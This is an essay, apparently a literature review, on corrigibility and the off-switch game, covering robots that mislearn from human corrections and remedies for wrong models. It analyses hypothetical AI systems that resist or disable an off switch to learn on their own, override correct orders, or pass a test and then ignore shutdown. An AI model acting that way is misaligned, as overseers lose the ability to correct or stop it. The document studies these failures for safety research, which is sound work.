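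If questions take up the person's time, that loss counts against waiting. Δ is the largest loss at which the robot would still ask. In the cup example with a rational person, Δ is 1.2, but for the robot with the narrow prior it is 0.006, so almost any delay would lead that robot to act without asking.

Freedman and Gleave take some reassurance from the fact that their robots, when they fail, usually pause or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. But this reassurance depends on the robot having a sound model, since Carey's faulty robot does carry out the rejected plan. A commenter on the essay similarly argues that human irrationality does little harm if the robot knows exactly how people go wrong, and that the serious failures come from a wrong model of human behaviour or a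 wrong prior over values.

### Misleading answers and the theory of decisions

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines how certain the robot has to be that it has understood the person. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Rob asks and her answer is always right, the expected value is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, where 45 is the hotel's average value to her if she wants it.

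If her answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because of a bad connection or because she is not honest with herself, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε. If ε is above about 1.2 per cent, this is less than 40, so Rob books without asking. The more confident Rob is to begin with, the smaller the error rate needed for this to happen.

The threshold is so low partly because Neth assumes that a misleading answer is equally likely however much is at stake. Under the noisily rational model, most mistakes concern options that Alice hardly cares about. With that model and the same prior, Rob would keep asking as long as she was wrong less than about 8 per cent of the time. The size of the problem therefore depends on how people make mistakes, but it arises under any realistic model, because if Alice makes any mistakes, Rob stops asking once he is confident enough.

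Neth also separates learning from deferring, which the original argument treats as equivalent. At ε = 2 per cent, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice's answer, but will book the hotel whatever she says. Free information cannot make Rob's decision worse as long as Rob can ignore it. The off switch requires Rob to defer, which means giving up the ability to ignore Alice's answer.

Even the claim that Rob values information relies on two assumptions. The first is that Rob maximises expected utility. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them may avoid information because it could be misleading. The second is that Rob is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth points out that an agent that accepts it might update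 incorrectly can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

Alice is sometimes wrong, so Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior will not always defer to her. But the off-switch approach was meant to protect people from designers' mistakes about what people want. If errors in communication are possible, that protection depends on the designers having chosen a good prior over what people want, which may be just as hard as choosing a good reward function.

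### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on a system's other sources of information as well as the accuracy of its beliefs.

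In the cup example, waiting for a rational person who answers without reducing the payoff is worth 3.2. Perfect information could provide no more than that, so no other source is better. If she gets 5 per cent of her decisions wrong, waiting is worth 2.98. The robot would then accept a loss of up to 0.22 to disable the switch and learn the truth from another source.

The incentive is stronger if the robot could do more good by staying on. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that considers three possible objectives equally likely. It starts to pursue the first, sees people moving towards the switch, and concludes that the first is wrong. It could now guess between the other two, compromise between them, or let people switch it off and pursue the right objective themselves. Suppose a compromise is worth 5, people's own efforts are worth 7, and the AI could achieve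 10 if it knew the right objective. It then prefers shutdown to a compromise, as supporters of the approach want.

But the AI can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which objective is right, and then pursue that one. This is worth 10 minus the value lost to the delay, so it is better than shutdown as long as that loss is below 3. An AI that can predict this has a reason to resist the switch from the start, while it is still uncertain.

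Making the AI believe that it cannot learn any more does not solve the problem. The AI defers only because it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right objective, and if it thinks that, it can still learn by watching them. Uncertainty that no observation could reduce does not make the AI defer, because it then maximises the average of the objectives it still considers possible, as it would a fixed goal.

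If the AI correctly learned what people want, staying on would do them no harm. Arbital accepts this, and adds that people would then hardly need a switch. The argument is worrying if the true objective is missing from the AI's list, or if its learning method leads it to the wrong one. The AI then becomes confident in a false objective, like the cup robot after five sideways pushes, and loses its incentive to defer when people most need the switch.

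### The case for the defence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left model misspecification to future work, but warned that a robot which is overconfident about its objective will be difficult to correct. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when it was as uncertain as the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that made it more likely to ask but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. They therefore advised designers to represent uncertainty accurately rather than make it as large as possible.

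Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) published replies from Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers who introduced the off-switch game. Russell objects that the argument about fully updated deference assumes an AI that is completely certain of a terrible objective, which could happen only if its designers gave every other objective zero probability. An AI that starts with a weak prior, spread over many possibilities, would converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Russell also doubts that the AI could simply stay on and observe. Observing could itself do harm, for example if the AI were blocking a railway line, so unless the AI is sure that it doesn't, it has a reason to ask about that too.

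Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has promoted the argument, replies that an AI can stop asking while still uncertain, as long as it expects that further information would not be worth gathering. He believes that by then, any learning rule people can currently write down would have settled far from what they value. Even a perfect rule would produce an AI that acts well by itself rather than one that lets people correct it, so a single mistake in the rule would leave them unable to fix it. Astral Codex Ten identifies the central disagreement as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

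Russell's most specific reply concerns a prior that excludes the truth but includes something very close to it. He argues that if pursuing the nearest available objective gives people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without the AI. The argument is sound if the loss is that small, but the loss depends on what results from the robot's actions, and a small omission by the designers can lead to a large loss. The cup robot might lack only one feature, distance from the woman's body. The omission would do her no harm if the robot crossed an empty room, but if it carried hot coffee past her face, the missing feature could matter more than everything the robot had learned correctly.

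## When missing features make a robot disobey orders

A robot that lacks a feature can override a person's orders as well as misread her pushes. Milli and colleagues showed this in an assistance game where a person gives orders to a robot that is learning her objective. *The Off-Switch Game* treated the robot's uncertainty as given. In Milli and colleagues' game, the robot reduces its uncertainty by observing her orders, so its list of features affects both what it learns and when it obeys.

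### What a robot gains by disobeying

In each round, the person orders one of several actions, and the robot carries out either that action or a different one. As in other assistance games, they share a reward. Only the person knows its weights, but she still sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot never observes the reward, so it can learn only from her orders. The rounds are independent, so a bad choice in one does not affect the next.

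Milli and colleagues track two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the person orders. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward the robot earns on average than it would by following every order.

In an invented example, a robot can carry a cup along a low path or a high one. The right path is worth 1 to the woman it serves and the wrong one is worth 0. She always wants the low path but orders the high one by mistake 20 per cent of the time, and the robot knows her error rate. At first the robot thinks she is equally likely to want either path. It then hears eight orders for the low path and two for the high one. Each order is four times as likely if it matches what she wants, so the six extra orders for the low path make the odds 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1 that she wants it. From then on the robot takes the low path whatever she orders. It scores 1 per round, while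 an obedient robot would average 0.8, so its autonomy advantage is 0.2. Its obedience is 80 per cent because that is how often she orders the low path.

A robot with a correct model does at least as well on average by deciding for itself as by obeying, because it can always choose to follow the order. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it gains by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns, the share of orders it obeys falls to the share that are right. The robot can eventually gain more by disobeying people who make more mistakes, but it takes longer to learn from them.

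Now suppose the woman never makes a mistake. She wants the high path when her child is at the table, which happens 20 per cent of the time, but the robot has no feature for the child. It receives the same mixture of orders as before, treats the orders for the high path as mistakes, and overrides them. An obedient robot would earn 1 per round and this one earns 0.8, so the autonomy advantage is −0.2. The robot reasons the same way in both cases and cannot use its observations to distinguish them.

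### Orders that no objective explains

Such a robot cannot follow some orders, however often the person repeats them. The robot estimates the weights and picks the action with the highest reward under its estimate. If no weights it can represent make an action the best, it never picks that action. Milli and colleagues state this as a lemma and illustrate it with three actions and two features.

| Action | Features | Reward with weights θ₁ and θ₂ |
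|---|---|---|
| First | (−1, −1) | −(θ₁ + θ₂) |
| Middle | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Third | (1, 1) | θ₁ + θ₂ |

The third action is best if the two weights add up to more than zero, and the first is best if they add up to less than zero. If they add up to exactly zero, all three actions tie, so the middle action is never strictly better than both of the others.

Suppose the first action lowers the cup and moves it towards a laptop, the middle one keeps it still, and the third raises it and moves it away. The robot's model then implies that one of the two movements is always at least as good as staying still. An order to stay still is also equally likely whether the person prefers the first action or the third, so it does not help the robot choose between them.

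If her first order is to stay still, the robot's best estimate is a three-way tie, and it would obey if it settled ties in her favour. But any other evidence breaks the tie. Suppose she orders the third action once and then orders the robot to stay still nine times. The weights that best explain all ten orders still add up to slightly more than zero, so the robot keeps raising the cup. More orders to stay still would shrink that sum but never bring it to zero.

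The same thing happens to any action whose features are an average of other actions' features. Its reward is the same average of their rewards, and an average cannot be higher than the highest number in it. Such a robot therefore has particular trouble accepting compromises, and also stopping, if stopping lies halfway between two opposite movements. In this example, adding a feature for whether the robot is moving at all would solve the problem, because a large enough penalty for movement would make staying still the best action.

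### Simulations with missing and extra features

To measure the effect of a wrong feature list, Milli and colleagues simulated a person who chose among ten actions and cared about ten features. They drew the weights and feature values at random from a bell curve centred on zero and set the human noise level, T, to 2. The robot saw between one and twenty features, and any beyond the tenth were irrelevant to the person. It estimated her weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made her orders most probable, with no prior belief about what she wanted.

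The robot obeyed less when its model was missing features than it would have with the correct model, and its autonomy advantage could fall below zero. It obeyed more when its model had extra features, and its autonomy advantage stayed positive.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how these effects change over time. At the start, missing features already make the robot too disobedient, while extra ones have no effect. By the tenth step, both leave the person worse off. The robot with extra features has become too obedient and fails to correct mistakes it could have detected. By the hundredth step, it has learned to ignore the irrelevant features and the loss has disappeared. The robot with missing features never recovers and keeps overriding orders that were right.

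More data cannot help a robot that is missing a feature, because the weights it needs are outside its hypothesis space. A robot with extra features can still represent the person's true objective by giving the irrelevant ones a weight of zero. Hadfield-Menell compares the difference to a problem in economics, where teachers who are paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Extra features make everything the person values somewhat harder for the robot to learn, whereas a missing feature prevents it from learning one part at all, so it sacrifices that part to gain more of the rest.

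The loss depends on how much the robot is missing. In this simulation, the robot's eventual reward is proportional to the length of the part of the weight vector it can see. On average, a robot with nine of the ten features would earn about 95 per cent of the best possible reward, one with five would earn 69 per cent, and one with a single feature 26 per cent. By a rough calculation, the simulated person's orders earn about 70 per cent, so autonomy starts to do worse than obedience when the robot lacks about half of the features.

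These percentages assume that all ten features matter equally on average. If the missing feature had ten times the weight of each of the others, a robot with the other nine would earn only 29 per cent of the best possible reward. The woman's distance from a cup of hot coffee could be such a feature.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards giving the robot too many features. Their simulations support this when the robot has every relevant feature, but they did not test a robot that had many irrelevant features and still lacked an important one. Such a robot would probably obey more at first, because it could find some explanation for almost any order, and then start to override orders once it had learned that the irrelevant features do not matter. Other researchers could test this case with the published code for the experiments. No people took part in the study, and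 real preferences are unlikely to resemble the independent random numbers used in the simulations.

### Misjudging how rational the person is

A robot can also be wrong about how often the person makes mistakes. Suppose it is at first 90 per cent sure that the woman wants the low path, and she orders the high one. If it thinks she is wrong 5 per cent of the time, her order is 19 times as likely if she wants the high path as if she wants the low one. The probability it gives to her wanting the high path rises from 10 to 68 per cent, and it obeys. If it thinks she is wrong 20 per cent of the time, that probability rises to only 31 per cent, and it disobeys.

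According to Hadfield-Menell, a robot that uses a prior optimally generally obeys too much if it overestimates the human's rationality and too little if it underestimates it.

The maximum-likelihood robot does not have this problem. Changing the noise level T has the same effect as rescaling the weights, so a wrong T changes only the size of the weights the robot estimates. It still ranks the actions in the same order and makes the same choice. Milli and colleagues prove this and suggest that a theoretically optimal robot may be a worse choice in practice, because its behaviour depends on getting T right.

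The protection covers only the amount of noise. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not noisily rational, and people's mistakes may follow patterns that no value of T describes. A person may also choose an order for what it teaches the robot rather than because it is the best action at that moment. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2020) compared a robot that assumes people are teaching it with one that takes their behaviour literally. It proved that the literal reading is more robust when the robot may have the wrong model of the person. Experiments with human data supported the result, though neither assumption gives the robot a feature it is missing.

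### The burn-in test

Milli and colleagues detect missing features using another property of maximum likelihood, which is that the robot follows any first order it can explain. The weights that best explain a single order make the ordered action the best one, provided that such weights exist and the robot allows them to be large enough. Milli and colleagues also prove that this robot obeys a first order whenever any robot that acts on estimated weights would. A robot with a strong prior might refuse the same order because its prior already favored a different objective.

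If nearly every action is best under some weights, a robot with the right features should follow nearly every first order. The test checks whether it does:

1. The robot obeys the person for a fixed number of rounds, which was ten in the simulation.
2. It takes each of those orders separately, estimates the weights as if that order were the first, and checks whether it would have followed it.
3. If the share it would have followed is close to one, the robot starts to act on its own estimate, using all the orders it has heard.
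4. If the share is lower than that, the robot keeps obeying.

Suppose the cup robot measures only height and can choose among paths 10, 20 and 50 centimetres above the table. The woman orders the 20-centimetre path because it passes farthest from her body. No weight on height makes that path the best, and the weight that best fits her order favours the 10-centimetre path. If she gave the same order ten times, the robot would disobey every time if it acted on that weight. It fails the test, so it keeps carrying the cup where she tells it to.

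In the simulations, a robot with missing features had a higher autonomy advantage with the test than without it. When no features were missing, the test did not reduce the robot's performance.

In this case, the robot therefore becomes more obedient when it cannot explain the person's input, whereas an arm that dismisses unexplained pushes gives the person less say. The difference comes partly from the design and partly from what the person provides. An order names a complete action, so the robot can carry it out without knowing the reason for it. A push shows only a direction at one moment, so the robot has to interpret it to plan the rest of the path.

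A robot that fails the test will obey even mistaken orders. For example, a self-driving car that had failed it would let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Milli and colleagues use this case to argue against blind obedience.

The test also fails to detect many missing features. When ten actions have nine or more randomly drawn features, every action is the best one under some weights. A robot that lacks one of the ten features in the simulation can therefore find weights that fit any first order, so it passes the test. This is harmless on average, because nine features are enough for autonomy to be beneficial, but it is dangerous if the missing feature matters far more than the rest.

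With only two actions, the test can miss a gap of any size. In the example of the child at the table, the robot can treat each order as evidence that the woman likes the kind of path she asked for, low or high. It would therefore have followed each of the ten orders considered alone, so it passes the test. It then combines the orders, concludes that she prefers the low path, and overrides her whenever the child is there. Checking whether the ten orders fit together would reveal the inconsistency, but not whether a missing feature or her own carelessness caused it.

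### Carey's counterexample

Carey describes a robot that passes the test because of an error elsewhere in its model. As in his shutdown games, the error is in something the robot treats as certain. In each round, the person can order a good action or a bad one, and always orders the good one. The robot's programmers mistakenly gave both actions the same label, so the robot cannot tell them apart. Whenever it chooses that label for itself, it performs the bad action.

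In a household version, the two actions might be setting a cup down and dropping it, which the robot represents with the single label "release". The woman orders it to set the cup down ten times. The robot interprets each order as "release", which its model predicts correctly, so it passes the test. It then starts to act on its own estimate and drops the cup in every round. The total loss has no limit because nothing in the model makes the robot stop.

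The test fails because it compares the robot's predictions with the person's orders after the robot has translated both into its own labels. A missing feature can make her orders look strange to the robot, but this error makes them look perfectly consistent. Carey points out that if the good action is shutting down, the robot can pass the test and then ignore orders to shut down permanently.

Continuing to obey might not help either. If the wrong label also affects how the robot carries out orders, the robot will drop the cup when she tells it to set the cup down. She can object only by repeating the order, and the robot treats each repetition as more evidence that she wants what it is doing.

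## What distrust of corrections does to the off-switch incentive

A robot that cannot explain a person's corrections has some reason to think she acts erratically. In the off-switch game, believing this gives the robot less reason to let her decide whether to switch it off. A robot that detects a fault in its own model may therefore become harder to stop.

Bobu and colleagues supply the first step of the argument and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues the second, but neither group draws the inference that connects them. None of the robot experiments tested shutdown, and the numbers in the examples below are invented, so the argument shows how such a failure could happen but not how often it would.

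### Two readings of an unexplained correction

Suppose the woman pushes the arm sideways and none of the cup robot's objectives accounts for the push. Bobu and colleagues (2018) write that people who make such a push probably meant to correct "something else (or possibly nothing at all)". β is low whether she meant something else, in which case the robot's model is missing a feature, or nothing, in which case the push was noise.

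A person's push may be random, or it may be a reaction to something the robot cannot represent. The push is poor evidence about height either way, so the robot can avoid learning a false lesson without determining which explanation is right. But the two explanations have opposite implications for the off switch. If she pushes at random, she may press the switch at random too, and the robot gains little by waiting for her. If she is reacting to something the robot cannot represent, she has information about the path that it lacks, and her decision is worth more than the robot had assumed.

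Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that even a robot that knows exactly what a person values may need an off switch, because it may lack a fact that she has and choose an action she knows to be disastrous. A robot that attributes every puzzling push to noise in effect assumes that she knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. Garber and colleagues found that an assistant never needs to defer in that case.

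### How each reading changes the incentive

In the earlier example, the robot gives its planned path an 80 per cent chance of being worth +4 to the woman and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −6. Acting without asking is worth 2.0. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, waiting for her is worth 0.8 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 6 × e, or 3.2 − 4.4e. The incentive to defer is therefore

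Δ = 1.2 − 4.4e

This falls to zero when e is about 0.27. The table shows what happens if the robot starts with e = 0.05 and then receives several corrections it cannot explain.

| What the robot concludes | Chance that the path is bad | e | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.98 | 0.98 |
| She is careless | 20% | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.44 | −0.56 |
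| Its model is missing something | 50% | 0.05 | −1.00 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Both | 50% | 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the robot blames her, it stops waiting and carries the cup along its planned path. If it blames its own model, it expects the path to do harm, so its best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, which is worth 0. Waiting is still worth 1.75 more. If it blames both, it is indifferent between waiting and switching itself off, and it takes the bad path only if she approves it by mistake.

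A constant error rate is a simplification. Under the noisily rational model, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the result is similar. With the original 80 and 20 per cent, Δ reaches zero at a noise level of about T = 4.6, where she stops a good path 30 per cent of the time and allows a bad one 21 per cent of the time. If the robot concludes that β = 0, it expects her to decide by coin toss, and Δ is −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch that goes off at random to a lightning strike.

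*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports part of this argument. It proves that, in its model, when a person's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The table shows that this uncertainty may not be enough, since the robot that blames her is as unsure about the path as before. The paper analyses a single exchange and leaves repeated ones for later work, but a robot's opinion of a person would change mainly through repetition.

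A robot's trust in a person's corrections could fall quickly. Suppose the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that the person is careful, with an error rate of 5 per cent, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she is careless, with an error rate of 40 per cent. It counts every correction it cannot explain as a mistake, so each one is eight times as likely if she is careless as if she is careful.

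| Unexplained corrections so far | Probability that she is careless | Average e | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 47% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.36 | −0.37 |

Two pushes are enough to make the robot stop waiting, though its belief about the path has not changed.

### Why more evidence may not settle the question

The robot in this example goes wrong because it considers only one explanation for puzzling corrections, which is that the human is careless. Suppose its designers add a second explanation, that its model is missing a feature, and puzzling corrections are equally likely under both. Each new correction then makes the robot more certain that something is wrong, but the odds between the two explanations stay where the designers set them.

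The robot should keep waiting even when those odds favour carelessness quite strongly. If she is careless, waiting is worth 0.56 less than acting. If the model is missing a feature, waiting is worth 1.75 and acting −1.00, a difference of 2.75. Once the robot is sure that one of these two explanations is true, it should wait if it gives the missing feature a probability above about 17 per cent. A robot whose designers left out that explanation cannot give it any probability, so it never reaches this threshold.

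The 17 per cent threshold depends on how much harm a bad path does. If the bad path were worth −1 instead of −6, the robot would need to be about 76 per cent sure that a feature was missing for waiting to be the better choice. A robot carrying hot coffee past someone's face should therefore defer to her more readily than one that might put a spoon in the wrong drawer.

Watching a person for longer does not, in general, allow a robot to work out what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns, what a person wants and how she turns those wants into actions. It shows that many different pairs produce exactly the same behaviour, so observing her in more situations cannot single out the true pair. Preferring simple explanations is not enough either, because it can leave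 in place wrong pairs that would lead the robot to serve her very badly. To choose between the pairs, the robot needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it cannot get from observation alone.

*The Veto Variable* applies this result to the off switch. The standard argument for deference assumes that a person's decision is informative about what she wants. The paper calls that assumption an engineering commitment, meaning that designers have to decide how far the robot should trust people because the robot cannot work it out just by watching them.

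With suitable assumptions, a robot can distinguish between some explanations for a person's behavior by asking her a question. For example, she may neglect a feature in a demonstration because she does not care about it or because she forgot it. Merker and colleagues describe their robot's question about a named feature as a causal intervention because it changes what she attends to. If she still neglects the feature afterwards, she probably does not care about it. But the cup robot cannot ask about a feature that is missing from its list.

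### Is a stop command a correction like any other?

The argument so far assumes that how much a robot trusts a person's pushes affects how it treats her use of the off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a framework in which pushes and use of the switch are both evidence about the same objective. They model each human input as a choice from a set of options and translate each option into a path that the robot can evaluate.

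With an off switch, a person can press it or do nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the path so far, followed by standing still for the rest of the task. Doing nothing corresponds to the path the robot had planned. Written in terms of costs, the probability that she presses the switch is

P(press | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of stopping) / (exp(−β × cost of stopping) + exp(−β × cost of continuing))

If someone switches a robot off in a panic, Jeon and colleagues want the robot to stop, infer that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward, and avoid doing it next time.

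What the robot infers from a press of the switch depends on which features it measures. Suppose the cup robot measures only height, and the woman presses the switch because the coffee is about to pass her face. The robot has five points left on its path, all 0.5 metres above the table. The remaining heights add up to 2.5 whether it continues or stops where it is. The two options therefore score equally whatever the weight on height, and the press has a probability of one half under every objective. The robot learns nothing from the press, however rational it believes her to be, and when someone restarts it, it plans the same path past her face.

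If the path slopes downwards, pressing the stop button teaches the robot something false, which is another case of unintended learning. Suppose the five remaining points are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres above the table, for a total of 1.5. Stopping at the first keeps the cup at 0.5 metres for all five, for a total of 2.5. Suppose also that the robot starts with equal belief in a weight of 1, meaning that she wants the cup lower, and a weight of −1, meaning that she wants it higher. At β = 1, her press raises the probability that she wants it higher to 73 per cent.

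A stop button also gives her no way to explain what she wants. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) describes a similar limit in a robot whose trained controller stays fixed while a person's correction adds an adjustment to its movements. That adjustment cannot express "the other bowl", so the robot never arrives at what the person means, however much feedback she gives. A button press carries even less information, because it can only signal whether to stop or continue.

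### A press that the robot cannot explain

The formula for β̂ does not work for a button, because it measures wasted effort and a button takes about the same effort to press whatever the reason. A robot could still keep a joint belief over the possible objectives and β. Suppose that finishing the task is 1 unit better than stopping under every objective the robot considers, and that it gives equal probability to β = 0 and β = 5. The woman then presses the switch for a reason the robot cannot represent. The probability of a press is one half if β = 0 and 0.7 per cent if β = 5, so the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that she acts at random. If it is considering several objectives, its belief about which is right does not change.

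Even before she pressed the switch, this robot had no incentive to wait for her, because it gave no probability to her being better off if it stopped. It expected her to press the switch 25 per cent of the time, so it expected to lose 0.25 by waiting. Pressing the switch is the clearest objection she can make, but it raises the robot's expected loss from deferring to her to 0.49, nearly doubling its expected gain from bypassing her.

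People are also likely to use the switch when the robot already distrusts their input. Carey interprets the shutdown button proposed by Soares and colleagues as a last resort for when a system has refused a suggestion from its programmers. On this reading, a stop command would often follow failed corrections. In the example with careful and careless people, the woman might push twice, see no improvement and reach for the switch. By then, her two pushes have already lowered the robot's incentive to wait to −0.37.

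The theory of deference relies on an assumption that this robot no longer holds. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the person never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better, and that the robot knows what the person has observed. A robot that has attributed several corrections to carelessness no longer assumes the first, because it expects needless requests. If it lacks a feature for distance from the person's body, it may not know what she has noticed, which would violate the second.

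The absence of a correction can also mislead the robot. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), existing methods assume that people can accurately judge when a correction is necessary, and the absence of one can count as approval. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, doing nothing is also evidence for the planned path. If the woman gives up after two pushes, or cannot reach the switch in time, a robot using this formula will take her inaction as a sign that she accepts the path.

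### Separate confidence for pushes and for the switch

A robot can have low confidence in someone's pushes without losing confidence in her use of the off switch. When Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of input, they give each kind its own β. They suggest that a low β might reflect the difficulty of physically correcting a heavy and unintuitive robot. Pressing a large button involves no such difficulty, so a robot could consider a person clumsy with the arm and still trust her to stop it. In the example above, e for the switch would stay at 0.05 and Δ at 0.98, however strange her pushes seemed.

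A separate β helps if the pushes really were clumsy. It does not help the robot detect a missing feature, and it does not stop the press itself from directly lowering the robot's confidence in the switch.

Jeon and colleagues also propose that the robot learn from a person's choice between kinds of feedback. If she switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, she presumably thought no correction would be good enough. They tested this in a simulated grid with patches of lava, where the person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. When every available correction led through lava, a robot that took her choice into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only that she had switched it off.

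The inference is reliable only if she chooses her kind of feedback sensibly. In a further simulation, averaged over 50 random reward functions, Jeon and colleagues had the person choose the kind of feedback at random. A robot that assumed she had chosen carefully ended up with badly distorted beliefs and made serious errors. They conclude that it is safer to drop the assumption for people who choose poorly. The cup robot would have a different problem. In its model, she can get any cup height she wants by pushing the cup up or down, so switching the robot off looks like an odd choice. The robot could take that choice as further evidence that she is erratic.

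### The case for discounting corrections

A defender of the robots could reply that declining to learn from a push is different from resisting it. The arm still gives way under the woman's hand, and nothing in the work of Bobu and colleagues lets the robot disable a switch or gives it a reason to try. Their method assesses each push separately, so two pushes the robot could not explain would not make it trust her third any less. The drop from 0.83 to −0.37 requires a robot that accumulates evidence about the person. The full joint belief that Bobu and colleagues use for demonstrations does accumulate evidence about β, as do the drones that predict pedestrians, but neither system decides whether to leave a switch working.

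Learning from every push can also weaken deference. Suppose a robot with no measure of confidence treats each sideways push as slight evidence that the woman likes its planned path, making it 1.5 times as likely that the path is good. After five such pushes, the probability of the bad case falls from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. With e still at 0.05, Δ is just below zero, so the robot stops waiting. A robot that discounts the same five pushes keeps its original doubt, and its Δ remains at 0.98. Here conservative learning preserves the uncertainty that the off-switch argument depends on. Jeon and colleagues similarly warn that a robot with the wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand.

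A robot also shouldn't follow every human input. It has good reason to distrust commands from the toddler in the self-driving car and the child who switches to manual driving by accident. If half of a toddler's decisions are wrong, then in the cup example waiting for the toddler's decision is worth 1.0 and acting without it is worth 2.0. If a robot always treated unexpected input as evidence that its model was wrong, it would follow accidental bumps to its arm as if they were corrections.

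These replies are convincing for a robot that discounts a single push without trusting the person less. They are weaker for one that also comes to doubt her later commands, as a household robot that adapts to its users might. A robot that discards a push also keeps its initial belief, whether or not that belief is right. The earlier robot, which gave the harmful path a probability of only 0.1 per cent, might have reconsidered if it had treated her puzzling push as a warning.

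### What the robotics papers took from the theory of deference

The two lines of work are closely linked through Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley when the papers appeared. She co-wrote the off-switch game paper, the study of obedience by Milli and colleagues, both papers on situational confidence, and the paper presenting the framework of Jeon and colleagues. The robotics papers still make little use of the argument that uncertainty should lead a robot to defer.

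Bobu and colleagues (2018) cite Milli and colleagues' obedience study once, when raising the possibility that a robot's hypothesis space is too small to capture everything a person cares about. They share this concern with Milli and colleagues but do not adopt their advice that robots with imperfect models should err on the side of obedience. Bobu and colleagues recommend that the robot learn less from the person. They do not discuss whether it should also defer to her more, and they do not cite the off-switch game.

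The 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues cites neither work. It does cite the original paper on assistance games, as an example of the game-theoretic analysis it sets aside, in which the person considers how the robot will respond to her. Bobu and colleagues assume that people usually don't do this when they demonstrate a task or correct a robot, which is reasonable for someone pushing a cup away. But the simplification also removes the question of deference. The robot in the off-switch game decides whether the person gets to make a choice at all, whereas in the 2020 model she has already acted and the robot only has to decide what to learn from it.

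Missing citations are weak evidence of what researchers thought. Both papers set out to prevent robots from learning false lessons, which did not require a theory of shutdown. Jeon and colleagues do cite the off-switch game as the source of the idea that pressing the switch is informative. Their formula describes what a robot should learn after someone presses the switch, but not whether the robot would have let her press it, two questions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had treated together.

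The separation matters most where the 2020 paper suggests that an assistive robot could dismiss corrections it cannot explain. This suggestion applies to human input in general and makes no exception for a command to stop.

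## Ways to keep a robot correctable when its model is wrong

Designers could make that exception themselves and give stop commands a separate route through the robot. They could also try to repair the robot's uncertainty, or write obedience into its goal. Each remedy needs some part of the system to work properly for a correction to take effect, and the remedies differ mainly in which part that is.

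### Wider models and more cautious ones

One remedy is to have the robot still defer because it is uncertain, but make it uncertain about more things. Adding features to its model is an easy way to do this, but it helps only if the longer list includes what the person cares about. The robot's model of human behavior can also be too narrow. Lazarski and Fisac, for example, simplify their analysis by leaving out moves that are very unlikely under every goal the robot considers, such as placing a block far from all the others. But such a move may be the best sign that the person wants something the robot has not considered.

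Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take the idea much further. Their agent can consider every model of the world that a computer program could approximate, a set so large that it is safe to assume it contains the truth. The agent keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95 per cent, then picks the plan with the best worst case across them. If a trusted mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst case, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

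Suppose the cup robot gives its path a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. The harmless case then has only 80 per cent of the probability, so a 95 per cent share must include the harmful case, and the robot does not take the path on its own. If its prior gives harm only a 0.1 per cent chance, the harmless case is enough to make up the 95 per cent share, and the robot goes ahead. Raising the share to 99.95 per cent includes the harmful case again, but no share can include a case that the prior rules out.

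Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, so designers don't have to list the dangers in advance. The proof requires the true world to be among the agent's models, and the full calculation is intractable. The probability that the agent asks its mentor also falls to zero over time. The mentor acts only when asked, so the method makes the agent cautious but does not give people lasting control.

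### An entry for whatever the list leaves out

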